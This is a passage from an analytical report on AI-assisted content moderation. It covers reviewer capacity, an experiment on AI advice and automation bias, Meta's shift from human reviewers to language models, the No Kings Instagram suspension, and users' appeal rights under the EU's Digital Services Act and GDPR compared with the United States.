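Someone has to decide in advance what happens to the other 904,000 posts. The platform might remove the 300,000 with the highest scores and leave up the 604,000 with the lowest. Whoever sets the two cut-off scores decides the outcome for over nine times as many posts as the reviewers do.

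If the platform dismisses half of its reviewers, another 48,000 posts a day go without human review, all of them uncertain cases by design. If 60 per cent of these posts break the rules, removing them all would take down 19,200 legitimate posts, while leaving them all up would keep 28,800 violations online. Reviewers with an error rate of 10 per cent would have made 4,800 mistakes on the same posts.

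By the same arithmetic, a platform has a good reason to use LLMs. If an LLM got 15 per cent of the uncertain posts wrong, it would make 7,200 mistakes, more than the reviewers but far fewer than either blanket rule. It could also check posts that no reviewer would have reached. Comparing the LLM with a careful human is therefore fair only for posts that the human would otherwise have seen.

Giving reviewers more time per post has a drawback too, because the team reviews fewer posts. Thirty seconds is enough to read the nurse's post several times, but hardly enough to find out that the ward closed last week and that the election is in November. A reviewer with two minutes could look this up, but the team would get through only a quarter as many posts. A platform can ease this trade-off by giving the extra time only to posts about politics, provided that its software recognises them.

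### Fifty people judging consumer disputes

A reviewer who sees the post may also see an AI suggestion. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested how such suggestions affect people judging disputes between a strong party and a weak one. They took 100 real disputes between customers and businesses from Dianping, a Chinese review platform, and asked 50 people which side was more credible. Half judged alone, while the rest saw a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system.

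The researchers made altered versions of each dispute by changing one detail at a time, for example by adding a reference to the platform's rules, a threat, an offer of compensation, technical jargon or a few irrelevant sentences. No participant saw more than one version of the same dispute. Each participant made 70 judgements on a five-point scale from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the customer.

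Among the people who judged alone, all five of these changes shifted support towards the merchant. A threat increased the share choosing "support the merchant" by 11.2 percentage points and an offer of compensation by 15.5 points. The threat had this effect even when the customer made it. In interviews, participants said that a merchant's threat seemed official, while a customer's seemed like an outburst.

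The advice weakened four of the five biases. In disputes with a threat, support for the customer was 12.1 points higher among people with advice than among those without it. Jargon no longer had a significant effect. However, the advice strengthened the effect of citing rules, with support for the merchant 8.3 points higher than in the group without advice. It also introduced a new bias, as participants gave weight to links that led nowhere. One participant trusted the links more on the assumption that the AI system had verified them.

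This last result is a kind of automation bias that the usual measures don't detect. The participant credited the system with a check it had never made, rather than following a wrong suggestion. Similarly, if a ministry reports the nurse's post and cites an article of the criminal code, and the moderation tool also displays a rule, the reviewer may assume the tool has confirmed the ministry's reading of the law.

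Advice that pointed out flaws in one side's statement moved participants towards the customer, whereas advice that gave reasons in favour of a side had no significant effect. Participants said the criticism made them consider the dispute from the opposite perspective, while the supporting reasons often repeated what they already thought.

Li and colleagues tested ten kinds of change in each group, so a few of these findings could appear significant by chance. Under a strict correction, which divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by ten, only the effects of threats and compensation would remain significant in the group without advice. The paper also prints the same test statistic, 4.375, for three different results. For the links, the reported p-value and effect size imply a statistic of about 3, so this looks like a copying error that does not affect the conclusion.

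A more serious limitation is that no AI system took part. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, based on the verdicts of Dianping users who had voted on the original disputes. They kept the recommended verdict the same when they added a threat or some jargon, so the details that misled the participants did not affect the advice. Such details might affect a real LLM's advice, since Li and colleagues cite evidence that LLMs acting as judges are sensitive to the length and order of what they read. An LLM that favored the longer statement could reinforce the participants' bias instead of correcting it. The experiment therefore shows how good advice can influence people who believe it comes from AI.

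The participants were also users of such platforms rather than moderators. Their average age was 26, and the researchers suggested that they stop after about ten disputes a day, while a reviewer in the capacity example sees 96 times as many. The experiments with emissions figures, medical images and aircraft did not use moderators either. Studies with working moderators are rare, partly because platforms control access to them. Professionals may resist bad suggestions better because they know the rules, or worse because they are tired and have a target to meet. Results from volunteers cannot show which effect is stronger.

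### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

Meta is meanwhile shifting many of these judgements from people to AI. On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI for enforcement and rely less on the outside companies that employ many of the people who review posts. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these companies, and Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* puts the number of contractors in the thousands. Meta did not say how many it would cut.

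The company supported the plan with early test results. Its new systems found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. They detected twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes, and cut user reports of impersonation by over 80 per cent for the most impersonated celebrities. These are useful improvements, but none concerns political speech. Unlike a fake login page, which is fake regardless of who is in government, the nurse's post can be a threat or a metaphor depending on events outside the post.

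Meta says it compares each model with its most experienced reviewers and deploys only those that consistently outperform its existing methods. People still handle the riskiest decisions and have the final say on appeals against disabled accounts. But they decide appeals after the account is disabled, which doesn't protect a campaign that loses its account on the day of a rally.

According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the Financial Times reported in June that LLMs had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, and that the company planned for them to handle nine out of ten for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the replacement of the first half to 2025. But World Journal's *Meta加速AI取代人工審查 年省數十億美元抵銷龐大AI支出*, a Chinese-language summary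 of the same report, dates it to 2026, which fits better with the March announcement.

Having LLMs handle half of review requests is a bigger change than having them handle half of all moderation decisions would be, because older systems had already settled the easy cases and left the requests for people. In the capacity example, reviewers had 96,000 posts a day. If LLMs took half, 50 reviewers could handle the rest. If they took 90 per cent, 9,600 posts would remain, and ten reviewers would be enough.

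The Financial Times's sources expected savings of billions of dollars a year, which would help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied that cost was the reason and pointed to tests since March in which LLMs made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 per cent more violations. Meta could have both motives, and although the savings do not make the models less accurate, they give managers a reason to move faster than the testing justifies.

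Some employees thought this was happening. In June, insiders complained that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that Meta had too little oversight and too few performance measures for such a rapid change. Meta rejected the criticism.

In November, employees made broader complaints to the Guardian. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays their description of "skeleton teams", some at half their former size. One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Employees also said that the AI systems handled nuance badly, especially in languages other than English, and that users now found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that its rules apply equally to everyone and that users can appeal.

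The loss of whole teams may matter more than the number of reviewers. Escalation works only if it reaches someone who knows the subject and can overrule the system. Without such a person, a reviewer who needs permission to restore the post cannot do so, even if they recognise the nurse's metaphor.

These employees are a small, self-selected group, and they have reason to be critical because their colleagues have just lost their jobs. But they also see failures that don't appear in published statistics. Their accounts are good evidence that some teams could no longer handle difficult cases, but not of how often the AI systems are wrong.

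Like Meta, TikTok has cut moderation jobs while automating more of the work. TikTok's cuts were in several countries, including Britain and Germany.

### What an average error rate leaves out

Meta repeated the figures of 13 and 10 per cent in November, now describing them as the results of its latest tests. They would be encouraging if they held for every kind of post. But "13 per cent fewer mistakes" is only a relative change, so the error rate could have fallen from 20 to 17.4 per cent or from 2 to 1.74 per cent.

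The total number of mistakes can also rise while the error rate falls. Suppose reviewers decide one million cases and get 5 per cent wrong, which makes 50,000 mistakes. An LLM that makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes per decision has an error rate of 4.35 per cent. If the platform uses the cheaper LLM to decide 1.2 million cases, it will make 52,200 mistakes. The total rises whenever volume grows by more than about 15 per cent. The additional decisions may still be worthwhile if they remove real threats, but more people will have posts wrongly removed.

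An improvement in average accuracy can also hide a decline for a small group. In the invented figures below, the model makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes than the reviewers overall, but more than twice as many as they do on political posts in less common languages.

| Type of post | Decisions | Reviewers' mistakes | Model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams, spam and other common cases | 950,000 | 95,000 (10%) | 76,000 (8%) |
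| Political posts in less common languages | 50,000 | 5,000 (10%) | 11,000 (22%) |
| All posts | 1,000,000 | 100,000 (10%) | 87,000 (8.7%) |

In response to concerns about language, Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, compared with around 80 languages previously, and can adapt to regional slang. Even a mediocre model could be an improvement for a language in which the company had few or no reviewers. But the employees' complaints concern accuracy in judging political jokes, which covering a language does not guarantee. Error rates for each language would settle the disagreement.

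An average also hides how serious each mistake is. A wrongly removed holiday photo counts the same as a wrongly removed notice about polling hours. A wrongful removal also counts the same as a missed threat, although the first silences somebody and the second may put a person in danger. A platform could give political posts extra weight during an election, but it would first have to decide how much more a mistake about a polling notice matters than one about a holiday photo. A platform that weights all mistakes equally is also making that decision, implicitly.

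The figures also depend on who defines a mistake. Investigators can often establish what happened when a password is stolen, but a model's decision on the nurse's post is checked against the opinion of Meta's experienced reviewers. If those reviewers tend to read angry political metaphors as threats, a model that does the same will count as accurate.

Human reviewers make less uniform mistakes than a single model does. A hundred reviewers will disagree about an ambiguous slogan, so some copies of it stay up. A single model will tend to treat all the copies alike, which is fairer when its decision is right but can quickly remove a movement's slogan from the whole platform when it is wrong.

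### Learning from past reviewers

According to heise online, Meta trained its LLMs partly on decisions that human reviewers had made in appeals. This is sensible because someone has usually looked at an appealed post more than once. It also means that past decisions by reviewers who no longer have a job still influence the results.

Suppose 100 nurses post the same slogan and reviewers remove 60 of the posts. A model that learns to predict the most likely ruling will remove all 100. If the slogan is a threat, the reviewers made 40 mistakes and the model makes none, but if it is a metaphor, the reviewers made 60 and the model makes 100. A model can therefore make fewer mistakes overall than the reviewers it learned from, as long as most of them are usually right, and still make more on the topics where most of them are wrong.

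Past moderation decisions may also be biased. Li and colleagues cite research finding that platforms were more likely to remove posts by political conservatives, transgender users and Black users. Differences in what people posted may explain part of this gap. A model trained on these decisions cannot separate bias from differences in content unless someone checks which removals were correct.

Appeals are also a selective sample, because they come only from people who noticed the removal, thought an appeal worthwhile and knew how to make one. An activist who fears attention from the authorities may not appeal a wrongful removal. A model trained mainly on appeals would then have few examples of such mistakes, and a test drawn from the same appeals would not reveal the gap.

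Meta also gets fewer new human decisions as it replaces reviewers. When the company introduces a new kind of enforcement technology, its review teams at first make the final decision on uncertain posts, and the technology learns from those decisions. A platform with ten reviewers instead of 100 gets a tenth as many decisions on new slogans, unless it employs people specifically to provide them. If those people see the model's suggestion before they decide, their decisions will partly repeat what the model already predicts. Having some reviewers decide without a suggestion would avoid this, but would lose some of the time the model saves.

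### The No Kings account

On Saturday 17 October 2026, opponents of President Trump gathered at thousands of events across the United States under the name No Kings. The organisers wanted to encourage early voting in the midterm elections on 3 November. At about 1:30 pm Eastern time, Meta's systems took the movement's Instagram account offline. Legum (2026) reports in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that it remained unavailable for about 90 minutes. The organisers still could not use the account when the public could see it again. Mint's *Outrage as Meta mistakenly suspends ‘No Kings Coalition’ Instagram account* reports that, according to the organisers, they regained full access at 5:33 pm, about four hours after the suspension.

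Just after 6 pm, Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the suspension an error. He said accounts that post, share or comment very frequently can trigger automated systems. The coalition objected that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours.

On Sunday, Stone gave a different explanation, which The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings’ Instagram in the Middle of Event* quotes at length. He now said the main trigger was the account's "reading" behaviour. Meta's network security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags in sudden bursts at about four times the earlier volume. The systems mistook this activity for a bot's and took the account offline. An automated re-review found the error an hour later and restored the account, but resolving the administrators' access problems took longer.

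The second explanation is more specific, and it addresses the coalition's point about how little it had posted. But Stone did not say which Claude tool was involved, who was running it or why, so outsiders could not verify the explanation. In *Meta apologises for ‘No Kings’ Instagram blackout as organisers demand answers*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the coalition still maintained on Monday that the explanation did not add up. The coalition also said it had received reports that other posts about No Kings and early voting were inaccessible or restricted. Those reports could be signs of deliberate suppression, a wider technical fault or ordinary variation in what Instagram shows people.

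A wrong first explanation weakens accountability, even if it is understandable on a Saturday afternoon. Anyone who relied on it would have asked Meta about posting limits instead of the actual problem.

The case is weaker evidence against AI content moderation than it may seem. According to Meta, the failure came from a system that detects suspicious traffic, not from an LLM misreading a political post. A moderator reviewing posts could not have prevented it, however much time she had. The decisions that mattered came earlier, when someone at Meta allowed the security system to take down a prominent political account without human approval and nobody made an exception for the day of the protests.

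The Oversight Board focused on those earlier decisions. According to The National, an Emirati newspaper, the Board said No Kings should have been in Meta's cross-check programme, which gives certain prominent accounts extra review before Meta acts against them. The Board thought this would probably have prevented the error, but that is true only if the security system checks the programme's list before it suspends an account. The Board also found it unclear why Meta's work on election integrity had not led to a much quicker solution.

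Although Meta cannot have a person check a million flags, limited reviewer capacity is a poor excuse here, because the case involved one account and the organisers had announced the date of the protests in advance. A single employee with the authority to restore accounts could probably have recognised the mistake within a minute. The lockout lasted about two and a half hours longer than the suspension, which suggests that reversing the automated decision was easier than finding someone to fix its consequences.

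### Brazil and the count of takedowns

The disputes in Brazil are harder to judge because courts were also issuing orders. Days before the second round of the presidential election, Instagram restricted and removed accounts that supported President Lula da Silva, who went on to win. Arab 48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), an Arabic summary of the Guardian's November report, includes Meta's reply that most account removals in Brazil followed court orders or electoral rules.

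If so, responsibility for many of these removals differs from responsibility in the No Kings case. When a judge orders a removal, she can give reasons for her decision, and Meta is mainly responsible for carrying it out correctly. Responsibility is less clear when Meta removes an account under electoral rules, because a person or system at Meta may still have had to decide whether the rule applied. "Most" also leaves some removals unexplained. Meta could resolve much of this uncertainty by stating which accounts fell under an order and which it removed on its own judgement.

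Lula's team separately accused Meta of intentionally hiding his profile from searches. Meta's reply about removals does not address this, since a profile can remain online and still be hard to find. Brazil's top electoral court doubled a daily fine against Meta because it found that Meta had not complied with an order about how its platforms display political content. The fine does not establish that Meta favoured a candidate or that an AI system was to blame.

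Employees who spoke to the Guardian thought that relying on AI had sometimes allowed Meta to draw attention away from controversial decisions about political content, Arab 48 reports. They said that changes to its algorithms after October 2023 had greatly reduced the visibility of Palestinian content. Using AI to deflect attention resembles the agency laundering that Rubel and colleagues describe, in which an organisation obscures its own part in a decision by pointing to a supposedly neutral process. But the employees also said that thousands of constantly changing factors influence how the systems rank and classify posts, so even insiders struggle to explain some decisions. They did not rule out political motives but admitted that these were hard to verify. Meta denies enforcing its rules selectively.

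The Guardian also reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, in countries including Brazil, Turkey and the United States. The monthly average rose from about 18 to about 110.

These numbers do not measure how often Meta makes mistakes. Repro Uncensored counts only the cases it learns about, so the total rises when more people know of the group or when it searches harder. The count also misses people who never report their case. Some of the takedowns may have been correct under Meta's rules or required by a court. The count also has no denominator, so if Meta removed many more accounts of every kind in 2026, takedowns of activists could rise sixfold without any change in the share of mistakes.

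The increase is still large enough to justify a closer look, particularly since it coincides with the spread of the new systems. To find out whether Meta's decisions became less accurate, independent reviewers would need a random sample of its account removals from both years. They would have to exclude court-ordered removals and judge the rest without knowing whether a person or a machine had made each decision.

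## Appeals and the right to human review of a moderation decision

The No Kings account was famous enough that Meta's spokesman publicly explained its mistaken suspension. A nurse with 200 followers has to use the ordinary appeal process. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) allows her to complain to the platform, take the dispute to an independent body and sue. These rights help her much more if a person who can understand her post reads it at some stage.

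### From the notice to the judge

Suppose the nurse lives in an EU country, and in mid-October a platform removes the post in which she told a minister, "In November we bury you." She can then take up to four steps.

| Step | Who decides | What she learns | Effect on the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | The platform, which has already decided | The rule, the facts, the role of automation and how to appeal | None |
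| Internal complaint (Article 20) | The platform | Its reasoned answer and her remaining options | The platform must restore the post if her complaint shows that it broke no rule |
| Dispute body (Article 21) | An independent body of her choice | Whether outsiders agree with the platform | None unless the platform follows the decision |
| Court | A judge | The judgment, and perhaps evidence from the platform | Binding |

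Article 17 requires the platform to give her enough detail to appeal effectively, but it does not require it to disclose the post's score, the threshold or who set the threshold. If the platform tells her only that she broke the rules on threats, she has to guess that the word "bury" was the problem.

Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system* reproduces Article 20, which gives her at least six months to complain free of charge. People who report posts have the same right, so the minister could have complained if he had reported her post and the platform had left it up.

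For the third step, she might choose Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Ireland that started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre asks the platform for the post and then judges whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights, but not whether the post was legal. Users pay nothing, and a decision takes 65 days on average. If the platform rejects the nurse's complaint within a week, she can expect an answer around Christmas, after the election.

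A user whose post is removed can go to court at any stage, and only a judge can force the platform to restore it. But few people sue over a single post. Paddy Leerssen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, says in Jahangir's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* (2025) that such disputes are usually worth too little to justify the expense. For most users, then, the last decision the platform has to carry out is its own response to their complaint.

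### Must a person read each complaint?

Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not rely solely on automated tools. It is unclear whether this entitles the nurse to have a person look at her complaint or only requires qualified people to oversee the system that answers it.

*Rights without reach*, by HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online, takes the stricter view that purely automated decisions on complaints are completely prohibited. The wording supports this view well. Paragraph 6 refers to the decisions in paragraph 5, which are the platform's answers to individual complainants about particular content. If a model rejects the nurse's complaint and nobody sees it, that answer rests solely on automated means, even if an expert checks a sample of other people's complaints every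 Friday. The provision also joins its two requirements with "and", and the second would add very little if supervising the system were enough.

The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman defend the opposite view in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). They point out that a person can supervise a process without handling every case. They also rely on Recital 58, the part of the law's preamble that explains Article 20. The recital describes conditions meant to ensure that complaint systems lead to swift and fair outcomes and "are subject to human review where automated means are used". Grammatically, "subject to human review" describes the systems, and the recital does not say that each complaint must be reviewed by a person.

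The recital is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system in which a person reads every complaint is also subject to human review. Recitals can help interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. The word "supervision" is better evidence, because legislators who wanted staff to judge every complaint from scratch could have written that staff must take the decisions. The two halves of Article 20(6) seem to fit together best if a qualified person has some part in each decision, even if only to confirm or reject what a model proposes. This reading is far from certain. Enarsson (2025) notes in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised* that case law on the DSA is limited and that the EU Court of Justice has not given clear guidance.

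The policy arguments are more evenly balanced. Griffin and Stallman think the main purposes of human review are to improve the system and to give users understandable reasons. They doubt that it serves anyone's dignity to have a badly paid worker on the other side of the world glance at a post. They argue that, because of automation bias, giving moderators more cases may lead to more rubber-stamping. They would prefer a smaller, better-paid group of experts to study representative samples and correct the system's recurring errors. If the system confused news reports about terrorism with recruitment material, for example, the experts would identify the features that distinguish them. They would also give more attention to sensitive subjects, such as political misinformation before a close election.

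However, the nurse needs a decision on her own post. The experts might discover in December that the model misreads metaphors about elections, which would help next year's posts, but hers would have stayed offline throughout the campaign. A person who read her complaint in October could have restored the post and reported the error. Somebody from outside the system would be especially useful if the platform uses the same model for removals and complaints, since the model may misread the metaphor both times.

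Griffin and Stallman also argue that platforms cannot have people review every contested decision. They cite YouTube, which removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. But those figures count all removals, and only some users complain. According to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which compiles the platforms' own reports, very large platforms decided 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome in the second half of 2025. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 1.5 million hours. A reviewer who works 115 eight-hour days in six months has 920 hours, so the platforms would need about 1,640 reviewers in total, or about 8,200 at ten minutes per complaint. Griffin and Stallman put Facebook's moderation workforce alone at 15,000.

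This calculation leaves out breaks, language skills and the 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, for which no outcomes are available. More people would probably complain if the process were easier or worked better. Still, reading every complaint seems possible, though expensive. The stronger objection seems to be that a two-minute check may not be good enough.

As an exception, Griffin and Stallman think people who lose all access to a platform should generally be able to appeal to a person. This is a sensible priority, but Article 20(6) does not distinguish between decisions about accounts and decisions about comments. If supervising the system meets the requirement for a decision about the nurse's post, it also does so for a decision about her whole account.

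Another compromise would let software accept complaints but allow only a person to reject them. That would protect the nurse but not the minister, because if he had reported the post, automatic restoration would be a decision against him that nobody had checked.

Even on the strict reading, a human reviewer gets involved only after someone complains. Enarsson concludes that the DSA partly shifts responsibility to users, who have to request human review.

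### When a score is already a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may offer her more. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This raises the question of whether a decision is still automated if a person approves it after seeing a score.

The EU Court of Justice dealt with a version of this question in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it would not disclose the details and argued that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the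 lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If the lender's refusal alone counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the lender, which did not know how the score was calculated. SCHUFA did know, but it would have had no duty to explain because it had not formally made a decision.

Applying this to the nurse's post raises three questions, the first of which is whether the decision was automated. If software removed the post by itself, it was, and *SCHUFA* adds nothing. The ruling becomes useful if a moderator saw a score of 0.71 and clicked "remove". If moderators nearly always follow the score, a court could treat the score as the real decision and the click as a formality. The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, whereas a platform usually controls both the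 score and the removal. The nurse therefore faces a smaller gap in legal protection than the loan applicant did. But the concern that the human decision is only nominal applies in both cases, and it could also influence how courts read "solely" in Article 20(6).

The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect on her. Some lawyers argue that any removal has legal effects because the platform is enforcing its contract with the user, but that seems too broad, since it would cover every comment caught by a spam filter. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a similarly significant effect must be more than trivial and important enough to deserve attention. Suspending a campaign account would probably qualify. Removing one post by a nurse with 200 followers is a closer case, though the timing, shortly before an election, strengthens her argument.

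At least one court has applied Article 22 to a social media platform. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in favour of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher. X had made his account harder to find after its software misjudged a post about a proposed EU law on child abuse material. The court found that the restriction affected him significantly, partly because he used the account for work. The judgment does not bind courts elsewhere, but it shows that a platform cannot assume Article 22 applies only to loans and jobs.

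Finally, Article 22 makes an exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, but the person can then demand human intervention, explain her point of view and contest the decision. It makes another exception for automated decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A platform would prefer this second exception and argue that the DSA authorises automated moderation, with the complaint system as the safeguard. That would bring the nurse back to the dispute over Article 20(6). If a court instead found that the DSA regulates automated moderation but doesn't authorise it, her claim to a human decision would be much clearer.

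Article 22 also restricts automated decisions based on data about political opinions, even when one of the exceptions applies. A platform would argue that it removed the nurse's post because it looked like a threat, regardless of her politics. That distinction is reasonable, but harder to maintain if the model learned to associate a movement's vocabulary with violence.

### How appeals end

In the second half of 2025, very large platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 per cent of the complaints with a disclosed outcome, or 17.7 million of 45.3 million, according to Maynard. TikTok did so in 46.2 per cent of complaints, Meta's two largest platforms in between 30 and 40 per cent, and YouTube in 9.6 per cent. The total also includes online shops such as SHEIN, which reversed its decisions in 93.5 per cent of complaints. The platforms reported these figures themselves and may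 not all define a complaint in the same way.

None of these figures measures the platform's error rate, because people choose whether to complain. In the invented example below, two platforms have the same reversal rate, but one makes ten times as many mistakes as the other.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Posts removed wrongly | 20,000 (2%) | 200,000 (20%) |
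| Complaints about wrong removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Complaints about correct removals | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Share of complaints reversed | 40% | 40% |

Half of the wronged users complain on Platform A, but only one in twenty do so on Platform B, perhaps because its form is hard to find. If the platforms decide every complaint correctly, the 10,000 reversals show that at least 1 per cent of removals on each platform were wrong. They don't show how many removals were wrong among posts whose authors never complained.

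Platforms also make mistakes when they decide complaints. A reviewer who defers to the original decision lowers the reversal rate without making removals more accurate. A platform may also reverse a decision because it has learned something it could not have known at first, such as what the nurse meant by "bury". YouTube's low rate could therefore mean that it removes posts more accurately, receives more hopeless complaints or is more reluctant to admit mistakes.

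The same platforms reported only 14,989 disputes before independent bodies, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints the platforms decided. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes and ruled against the platform in 85.5 per cent of them. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may be more likely to reach this stage, or that platforms may judge their own decisions too generously. Another explanation for the high rate is that many of these rulings were probably made without anyone looking at the content.

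Jahangir reported in October 2025 that Appeals Centre Europe had overturned over three-quarters of the 1,500 platform decisions it had ruled on. That share includes both decisions the Centre judged wrong and cases in which the platform did not supply the content. The Centre normally waits 30 days for the content and then may issue a "default decision" in the user's favour.

Appeals Centre Europe separates the two in its figures for April 2025 to March 2026, a period that partly overlaps with the first:

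| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 88 per cent of cases if defaults count as wins, and 59 per cent of those in which the Centre saw the content. For removed posts, they won 52 per cent of the nearly 600 cases it reviewed. The platform would probably classify the nurse's post as violence or crime. The Centre overturned 12 of 20 removals in that category, but 20 cases are too few to predict how hers would end.

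Without default decisions, a platform could block a review by withholding the post. Thomas Hughes, the Centre's chief executive, told Jahangir that platforms sometimes cannot locate the content and sometimes refuse to share it because they think the case falls outside the DSA. But a default decision contains no judgement about the post, and the platform can ignore it, so the nurse might gain nothing from winning by default except a favourable document.

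The problem is worst for suspended accounts, where the Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes but got the content it needed in fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in 35 per cent of the cases it could review. Platforms are obliged to engage with dispute bodies in good faith, which seems to require at least supplying the disputed content.

Even when the Appeals Centre decides a case on its merits, the platform may not carry out the decision. The Centre does not receive consistent information on whether platforms do so. Three civil society groups obtained more than 1,000 decisions on posts they had reported, and about two-thirds went against the platform. The Centre knows of only a handful that platforms have implemented. In a much smaller test, HateAid found that platforms removed the content in about two-thirds of the cases in which a dispute body asked them to.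 Most of these cases probably went to another body, User Rights, because HateAid took only two to the Appeals Centre.

### Getting a complaint through

Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid reported 301 posts and comments that its lawyers considered very likely illegal. It then filed 134 internal complaints and took 50 cases to dispute bodies. Unlike the nurse, it wanted platforms to remove other people's content. HateAid does not claim its results are representative, but it documented obstacles that users would struggle to prove alone.

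Sometimes users could not file a complaint. YouTube had a complaint procedure for reported videos but not for reported comments. X did not accept complaints when it rejected a report based on its own rules. TikTok sent confirmations without a reference number, so a person who had reported several comments could not tell which comment a confirmation was about.

When HateAid could complain, its success rate was 24 per cent in 2024 and 7.2 per cent in 2025. Lawyers had checked every case beforehand, so these should have been unusually strong complaints. The gap between these rates and the overall reversal rate of 39 per cent suggests that people who want content removed may do worse than people who want it restored, although HateAid's sample is small and covers only content it considered illegal.

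HateAid also doubted that people had decided all of its complaints. In 2024, TikTok answered 76 per cent of them after exactly 30 minutes, and over the whole project X answered 88 per cent in less than an hour. A person could still have taken part in a fast decision, and a platform might release its answers on a fixed schedule. But users cannot tell whether a person considered their complaint before it was rejected, which makes Article 20(6) hard to enforce on either reading. A platform could remove much of the doubt by telling each complainant whether a person read the complaint.

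Dispute bodies were also slow. Half of HateAid's 50 cases had no decision after 90 days, the normal limit under the DSA. ADROIT, a body in Malta, had decided none of its 11 cases.

Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard counts about 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube imposed 1.52 million. Many may have stopped spam. But the platform decides which complaints are unfounded, so an activist whose posts it repeatedly misreads could lose the ability to complain about its mistakes.

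Regulators have dealt with part of the access problem. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, because users could not explain why they were appealing or attach evidence (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The nurse could have appealed, but she could not have explained that "bury" meant "vote out".

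On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made commitments from Meta legally binding. They aim to make systems for reports and complaints easily accessible, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to add a text box for explanations and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. It must also make its tool for reporting illegal content accessible within two clicks, instead of the 11 to 20 previously needed.

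CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* reports that Meta avoided a fine. The Commission closed this part of the case without a final finding that the company broke the law. An investigation into the visibility of political content continues. The text box should help the nurse considerably, because the meaning of her post depends on facts that aren't in the post. But none of the reported commitments covers who reads her explanation. If only a model reads it, her chances depend on whether the model gives her explanation more weight than the word that triggered the removal.

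### A user in the United States

If the nurse lived in Ohio, she would have no general legal right to these protections. The DSA protects users in the EU, and the United States has no federal equivalent. A platform may notify her and offer an appeal, as Meta does, but it largely sets the terms and can change them. No regulator certifies independent bodies to hear cases like hers, and she would have no right comparable to the one in Article 22 of the GDPR.

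She would also be unlikely to win in court. The First Amendment protects her speech from the government but not from a private company. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the amendment also protects platforms' own choices about which posts to show. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, shields platforms from most lawsuits over content they remove.

Some states have tried to create appeal rights. A 2021 Texas law requires the largest platforms to explain removals and allow users to appeal, and a Florida law requires detailed explanations. Platforms challenged both laws, and in *Moody* the Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether such duties are constitutional. Opponents object that a platform forced to justify millions of editorial choices may make fewer of them. A supporter would answer that having to explain a removal does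 not oblige the platform to publish the post.

Powerful users can get better results when they contest a moderation decision. In January 2025, days after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the 2021 suspension of his accounts. Given that timing, the settlement is weak evidence of what a court would have awarded him, and even weaker evidence of what an ordinary user could expect.

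The difference for the nurse is smaller in practice than in law. In Europe, she is entitled to reasons for the decision, an answer to her complaint and an outside opinion, but that opinion would probably arrive after the election and would not bind the platform. In both places, she may get the quickest remedy if a journalist asks the company about her post, but journalists are more likely to ask about an account with a large following.

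## Transparency reports, audits and the Oversight Board

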